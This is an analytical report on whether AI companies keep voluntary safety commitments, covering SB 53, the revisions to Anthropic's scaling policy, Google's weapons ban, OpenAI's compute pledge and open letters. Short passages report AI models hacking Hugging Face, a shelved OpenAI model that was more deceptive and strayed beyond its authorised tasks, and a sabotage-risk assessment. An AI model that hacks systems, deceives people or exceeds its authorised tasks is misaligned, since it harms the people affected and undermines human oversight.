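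Legislators dropped some of the toughest provisions. In California, they added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An early version of RAISE would have banned developers from deploying models that posed too great a risk, but the final version does not. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped such provisions because of industry opposition and a worry that they were too prescriptive. If so, companies helped defeat a legal duty that closely resembled what the Seoul signatories had already promised.

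### What regulators can enforce

The table compares the main Seoul promises with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| Seoul promise | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Developers of the most powerful models must do so if their annual revenue is at least $500 million |
| Follow it | Developers must do so, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Be open about how they carry it out | Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about their risks or compliance |
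| Explain how outsiders help to assess risks | Developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Withhold a model if its risks are too high | The law contains no general duty to do this. The state could enforce it only if the developer's own framework promised it |

A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little, because a company need only adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can also keep revising its plan. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026. Revisions may improve a plan, but anyone alleging a breach must first work out which version applied at the time.

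The maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. Legislators cut it from $10 million and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis. The invented company from earlier could gain $40 million by skipping promised tests and would lose $100 million if someone found out. A $1 million fine would raise that loss to $101 million. The company would then do better financially by keeping its promise if the chance of detection were above 39.6% (40 ÷ 101), instead of 40%.

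SB 53 probably does more by making violations more likely to be detected. It protects employees who report problems and gives the attorney general a reason to ask for documents that no journalist could obtain. An official finding might also cost a company far more in lost customers than the fine.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of RAISE and $3 million for later ones. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

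General deception law covers companies too small for SB 53. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. The commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It can apply this test to a company that breaks a public promise, as it often has with promises about privacy. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order about its users' privacy.

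A case about the Seoul pledge would be harder to win. The commission would have to show that people chose a chatbot partly because of its maker's promises about catastrophic risk, which few customers have read. The company could say it meant the promise when it signed and later changed its mind, as the pledge allowed. The commission would have a better case against a company that claimed to have run a particular test and hadn't. SB 53's ban on misleading statements avoids part of this problem because it applies directly to what large developers say about their frameworks and catastrophic risks, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

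### Did the pledge prepare the law or delay it?

Supporters of pledges can point out that SB 53 came only 16 months after the Seoul pledge. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a law produces evidence for better laws later. If legislators had tried to write exact safety tests in 2024, they might well have chosen the wrong ones.

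Critics see SB 53, California's AI safety law, as one that companies largely designed for themselves. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is insufficient. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

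Critics are right that companies resisted stronger rules, but that doesn't show that the pledge delayed any. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, after Seoul. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not emphasise voluntary promises as a reason the bill was unnecessary. The pledge more likely affected the content of the law than its timing. It gave legislators a template that companies could accept, and for about a year few American states went much beyond it.

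Accidents then changed the politics more than pledges did. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. One likely reason is that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors.

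In November Newsom published proposals that go much further than SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards instead of the companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training and use, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier. The proposals are still only recommendations, but the state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

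### A voluntary scheme backed by state power

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to create a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that security agencies would build a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify. They could then give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed it without a law from Congress.

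Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive barred people who weren't US citizens from accessing them, and Anthropic withdrew both models. They returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). An essay for the Harvard Law Review questions whether export-control law fits this use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous.

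OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that didn't cooperate. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". By 8 July, Axios had reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner, who also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but Altman's own account supports the main point.

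OpenAI's delayed launch is a clearer case of influence than almost anything that followed the Seoul pledge. OpenAI had planned an open launch, the government objected, and OpenAI changed its plan to its own disadvantage. But the delay lasted about two weeks, and it happened because the government had power over the company. The government had just shut down a competitor's product, so its voluntary request was closer to an order.

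The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. Outsiders could read many of the promises made under the Seoul pledge but had no power to enforce them. The government can enforce its framework, but outsiders can't check whether it applies the same standard to every company or whether that standard has much to do with safety.

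## What do companies do when a promise becomes expensive to keep?

A company that regrets a public promise can keep it anyway. It can break the promise by acting against it while it is still in force. It can rewrite the promise first, so that its next actions comply with the new text. Or it can let the promise lapse, which means it stops acting on the promise without announcing that it has ended.

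Rewriting the promise is often a company's easiest option, because there is no breach to detect once the text has changed. It can also be fairly honest, since people can compare the old and new versions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any AI company. The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

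Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, which took effect in October 2024, widened the clause. It let the company lower its safeguards if another developer, even one that wasn't a bad actor, had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that it would then press the American government to regulate.

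Anthropic also changed smaller rules after finding them hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) still lists the shortfalls it admitted in October 2024, including finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It may well be right, and it reported the lapse itself, but lengthening a missed deadline also makes the next breach less likely without improving the company's conduct.

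On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which removed the pause commitment. Its main argument was that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It argued that the careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

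Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public might therefore have got a misleading picture of the danger.

Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Williams and Freund largely agree that many people understood it that way and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The escape clause is a poor defence, because few people who heard about the promise would have known about the clause. Anthropic may therefore have gained some trust it hadn't earned.

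### What replaced the promise

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did, but it weakened its promises about the future. The existing safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, controls on who can bypass those blocks, and protection against theft of the model weights. Anthropic used to promise security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. It now recommends that level of security to the whole industry but no longer promises to achieve it alone.

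The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until it was at least as careful as those competitors.

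Neither promise applies if a single careless competitor is close behind, which is when the race is most dangerous. This is also the most likely situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", though it will publicly grade itself against them. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead.

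Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one goal almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who look for such flaws in return for rewards, and Anthropic judged the comparison itself. The company also published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and let METR, the independent evaluator, review the section on AI that speeds up AI research.

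Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They value the reports and think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that it mostly assesses its own work, and that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports.

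Williams and Freund's case for honesty is persuasive only if Anthropic would not have kept the promise. Pausing is a company's own decision, not a fixed constraint like a shortage of electricity, and a written promise is supposed to make that decision harder to avoid. Williams and Freund themselves point out that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act.

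### The threshold Anthropic then crossed

The timing of the rewrite matters because one of Anthropic's models was close to a threshold in the old policy. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, that policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. In the company's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

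The new policy has one threshold for automated research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its researchers, or if it doubles the pace of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying the resources behind a model by 9, a year at double the pace is equivalent to multiplying them by 9 × 9 = 81.

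Even this definition was open to dispute. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but readers of the public version would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

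On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster.

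The declaration gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. The company relied on a forecast to announce that it had reached a dangerous threshold, before its current models had clearly crossed it. It might have hesitated if the announcement had triggered a pause. But the declaration also supports the critics, because Anthropic had removed its promise less than nine months before it might have had to keep it. The old policy would probably have required the company to show much stronger safeguards, stop, or publicly use its escape clause. Under the new one, it has to pursue its own security and alignment goals and report on them.

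### Google's ban on weapons work

Google's promise on weapons began with a staff protest. In 2017 the company started work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking Google to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned, Gizmodo reported. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract.

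Days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said the company would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

The promise was part of the reason Google withdrew in October 2018 from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, and it was not the favourite to win, so it may have given up less than the contract's full value. By December 2022 it was sharing a later Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Providing general computing services didn't clearly break a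 promise about weapons, because the wording left room for a lot of military work.

Google deleted its list of banned AI uses on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that companies were competing for AI leadership in an increasingly complex world, and that democracies should lead. Google replaced the ban with a promise of human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". By then, OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses, Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic was supplying Claude to those agencies through the software company Palantir.

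Five months after Google deleted the list, the Pentagon gave it an AI contract worth up to $200 million. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new platform for its roughly three million staff. The old list could have allowed both, since much of the work was administrative. A classified agreement in April 2026 would have been harder to reconcile with it. According to The Information, the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly states that neither side intends the AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without human control, but gives Google no veto.

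Google dropped its 2018 promise after more than six years. The staff who had won it couldn't stop its removal, perhaps because a public campaign against one contract is easier to organise than one to keep a paragraph on a website.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips that every team at an AI company wants.

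OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", which fixed the amount at the July 2023 level. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 a year later, the team's 20 units would have fallen to 5% of the total. OpenAI also didn't say whether the team would get its share at once or gradually, and it didn't publish how much computing power each team used.

The team didn't get even the smaller amount, according to a Fortune investigation in May 2024. Fortune's sources said that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, had just resigned and written that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months into its planned four years, and moved its work to other groups.

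If these accounts are right, OpenAI first broke the promise and then let it lapse. The company could argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that other teams' safety research should count. Outsiders can't test that argument without figures. The public learned of the shortfall, and of the well-being council's objection to adult mode, because people left and talked to a journalist.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

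In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it kept two other restrictions at a much higher immediate cost. Its contract with the Pentagon, also worth up to $200 million, did not cover mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 26 February Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He thought current AI was too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently.

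The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Under that label, military contractors would have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract. It told a court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's actions against Anthropic.

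Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic could not have counted on even this early, partial victory when it refused.

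Anthropic's refusal is the strongest example of an AI company keeping to a restriction when doing so was expensive. The refusal also brought a surge of new users and the approval of many AI researchers, some of whom Anthropic might want to hire. But a company that cared only about money is very unlikely to have refused just to get these benefits.

It is less clear that the written restriction caused the refusal, because Amodei evidently believed in it and might have refused even without a written restriction. The contract did help, because the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to give something up and the company could keep its promise by declining to sign, whereas keeping its pause commitment would have meant stopping its own engineers.

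### Models that companies held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

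In February, OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous rule in its framework in its own favour and released GPT-5.3-Codex. It made the opposite kind of choice with GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework may have become more demanding in practice, but releasing a deceptive model had also become riskier for the company after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it seems to have lost weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of models.

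Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the first and largest part of training. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the delay and other steps as a voluntary start on rules he wants governments to impose on everyone.

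Anthropic's delay in November was close to what its abandoned promise would have required, which was to wait until the safeguards were good enough. The company had refused in February to promise this. It delayed voluntarily, set the standard after seeing the situation, and chose how long to wait. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

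How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a race this close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which suggests that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so the AI model that starts training in January can benefit from it. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

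The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even this hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. Both criticisms are about how much safer the world will be. The delay could still have hurt Anthropic, since a company can lose ground to a competitor even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon.

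Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it had sold shares to the public, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to be expensive.

### Does cost, competition or wording predict the outcome?

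The table compares the six cases. The last two involve standards the companies set for themselves, and it isn't clear that either company had promised in advance to hold back its model.

| Promise or standard | Cost of keeping it | Competitors | Wording | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or certain surveillance | Military contracts, in a growing market | Had begun taking military work | Fairly clear on weapons, vague on surveillance | Rewrote it after more than six years |
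| OpenAI: 20% of compute for one safety team | Scarce chips that other teams wanted | Racing to build better models | A figure, but no schedule or public accounts | Reportedly broke it, then let it lapse |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | A halt of unknown length | Not bound by the promise | A clear principle with a wide exception | Rewrote it before having to pause |
| Anthropic: two excluded military uses | A contract of up to $200 million, and federal penalties | OpenAI signed its own agreement | Two named uses | Kept it |
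| OpenAI: alignment standards for GPT-6.1 Astra | A missed October launch | Selling strong models | Set and tested by OpenAI | Held the model back |
| Anthropic: higher standard for its next model | At least six weeks | A few months behind at most | No public measure | Delayed training |

Cost alone does not reliably predict whether a company will keep a promise. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon was probably the most expensive decision in the table when the company made it, and Anthropic kept its word. It gave up its pause commitment before the commitment had required a pause, because of the consequences it expected. Anthropic writes in its policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others carry on, "has not yet arisen".

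Companies seem to care more about whether a promise's cost has a limit than about how large it is. A company can estimate what it will lose by giving up a contract or missing a launch date, but not what it will lose by pausing until somebody solves a hard research problem or by staying out of a market that keeps growing. The companies kept to the limited restrictions and rewrote the open-ended ones. The exception is OpenAI's computing promise, which had a fixed size and term but was not kept.

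Competition explains more. Google and Anthropic both cited it when they rewrote their promises, though companies would probably cite competitors even if they had other reasons, because it makes a retreat sound responsible. But competition doesn't always change a company's decision. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic didn't change its mind even though OpenAI was willing to sign. A competitor that takes a contract gains money, but that doesn't stop Anthropic from building the most advanced models, whereas a long pause might. Companies appear to abandon promises mainly when they think keeping them would make them fall behind their competitors, and a six-week delay is too short to do that.

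Wording seems to affect how a company gets out of a promise more than whether it does. Google and Anthropic had published texts that staff and journalists could quote, so ignoring them would have been embarrassing, and both companies changed the text openly. OpenAI had published a percentage that no outsider could check, and it never had to announce a change. Exact wording is useful even when it doesn't hold a company to its promise, because the company has to back out publicly and give reasons.

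Six cases from three companies are too few to settle this, and they aren't a random sample. Companies have also had less time to abandon the promises they kept than the ones they broke. Google's ban would have counted as a kept promise in 2024. January will be a good test of Anthropic's delay, because Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. An extension would be more expensive than the first six weeks, since competitors will have had that time to catch up. Anthropic alone will judge whether it needs one.

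## Did the company leaders who signed open letters act on them?

Company leaders usually sign open letters in their own names, so a promise in a letter still applies when they change employers. They can break a promise only if the letter made one about their own conduct, such as not building a weapon, and a letter asking every company to pause does not. Among the best-known letters about AI, only one, from 2018, contains a clear promise of this kind. Some signatories' companies have since moved closer to the work the signatories promised not to do, though there is no public proof that the companies have done it.

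### What the signatories wrote

| Text | What it says | Kind of statement | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons pledge, 2018 | Signatories will have no part in lethal autonomous weapons | Promise about their own conduct | Helping anyone make, sell or use one |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Request to companies | Nothing, though a signatory who trained such a model would look insincere |
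| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Belief | Nothing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | Call for a ban | Nothing, though a signatory who built it would look insincere |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support work on ways to slow AI development | Request to a government | Nothing |
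| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 | Labs should agree on limits to how capable AI becomes | Proposal to competitors | Nothing yet, because it sets no limit |

### The promise about weapons

The Future of Life Institute, which also grades companies' safety practices, organised the 2018 pledge. More than 2,400 people had signed it when the institute announced it that July, Fortune (2018) reported. Some signatories had earlier asked the United Nations to consider regulating autonomous weapons, but the pledge was their first individual promise not to develop them, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

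The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits signatories not to take part in, or "support", anyone's work to develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, which it describes as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". This leaves room for a lot of military work, such as making drones that a soldier aims or software that sorts surveillance footage for an analyst. But "support" is a broad word, and a company could break the promise by knowingly supplying software for somebody else's autonomous weapon.

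DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also signed individually, according to the Future of Life Institute's list. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, also signed, but Google as a whole did not. Elon Musk signed as the head of SpaceX and Tesla, but neither company is on the list of organisations. Suleyman is still bound by his promise, but he now runs the AI division of Microsoft, which never made that promise.

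TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, had signed an internal letter that May asking the company to stop military customers from using its technology. They were worried by reports that Google sold cloud services and AI to the Israeli military, and argued that such work went against Google's AI principles. TIME's sources said that managers had given no meaningful response. The staff were asking for much more than the 2018 pledge required. The pledge would cover selling cloud services to an army only if the army used them for weapons that chose their own targets, which the staff didn't allege.

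In 2025, Hassabis helped announce that Google was dropping its ban on weapons work. That did not break his personal promise, since a company can drop a ban without building weapons. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 comes closer to breaking it, because Google reportedly has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI. If the Pentagon used Google's models in an autonomous weapon, DeepMind would arguably have supported the weapon's use. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but Hassabis has little power to prevent it.

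Dean has acted in the spirit of the pledge at least once. In March 2026, he joined employees of Google and OpenAI in a court filing that supported Anthropic after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, according to TechCrunch. He publicly sided with a competitor against one of his employer's customers.

Musk's case is harder to judge. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI, the AI company it had just bought, were competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop software that turns spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. A person would give the order, which might keep the work outside the pledge. But if an officer told a swarm to attack the vehicles on a hill and the software decided which vehicles to hit, the drones would be selecting targets. Musk is breaking his promise if SpaceX is building software that does this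 without a person approving every target, but whether it is isn't clear from Bloomberg's report.

### The pause that nobody took

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a smaller lab.

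No major lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, who had not signed the letter, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was close to what the signatories wanted, but Altman thought the letter lacked technical detail and did not present his plans as a response to it. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

Neither xAI nor Stability AI seems to have done anything that its head had asked other labs to stop. The letter didn't ask anyone to refrain from starting a company or training a model weaker than GPT-4, and the six-month pause it proposed would have ended in late September 2023. Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter. People have often called this hypocritical, and he did have something to gain, because a pause by the leading labs would have given a new competitor time to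 catch up. xAI released its first model, Grok, that November, and in xAI's own tests Grok scored below GPT-4. Stability AI released language models in April that were far weaker than GPT-4.

Musk later gave better evidence that he meant what he signed. In August 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor later vetoed. The bill would have applied to Musk's own company, xAI, if it trained a large enough model.

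The pause would have had little effect on the signatories' companies, because none of them was about to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies it would have affected much more, did not sign. This is a selection effect like the one among the White House signatories, so the conduct of those who did sign is weaker evidence of whether signing changes what companies do.

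### A belief and a ban

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. The statement didn't commit them to any action, but people can still ask whether they behaved as though they believed it.

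The record is mixed. Five weeks after its leaders signed, OpenAI promised computing power for safety research, but it reportedly never came close to keeping that promise. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. By 2025 OpenAI was lobbying against California's SB 53. This doesn't prove that the signatories were insincere. Amodei, for one, has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should be among those building it, though that belief is also very convenient for someone who runs an AI company.

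The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. More than 134,000 people have signed it, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had not signed it when it launched. About two weeks later, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman, who promised a "humanist" version that would serve people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

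Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had agreed in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, which required nothing of them, but they didn't sign a text that would have stopped their companies' main projects. Declining was at least more honest than signing a promise they would probably have broken.

### Proposals to slow down together

Leaders who defend going ahead often say that a company can't slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of several AI companies, makes the same point about competitive pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported that signatories included senior executives at competing companies.

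In May 2023, OpenAI founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Over the next three years, OpenAI competed as hard as any other AI company.

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that took away humanity's control of its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the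 first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

OpenAI has suggested one way to measure progress towards a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Researchers take the probability, p, that the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next, and calculate:

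loss = −(average of ln p), and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gave every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. At 1/4, its perplexity would be 4. A lower score is better, so a limit would be a score that no company's model could go below until the company had the agreed safeguards.

Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of a shared measure but saw problems with using perplexity. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Perplexity measures only the first stage, so a company could stay within the limit and put its effort into the second.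 Kaplan also thought the score would be easy to game.

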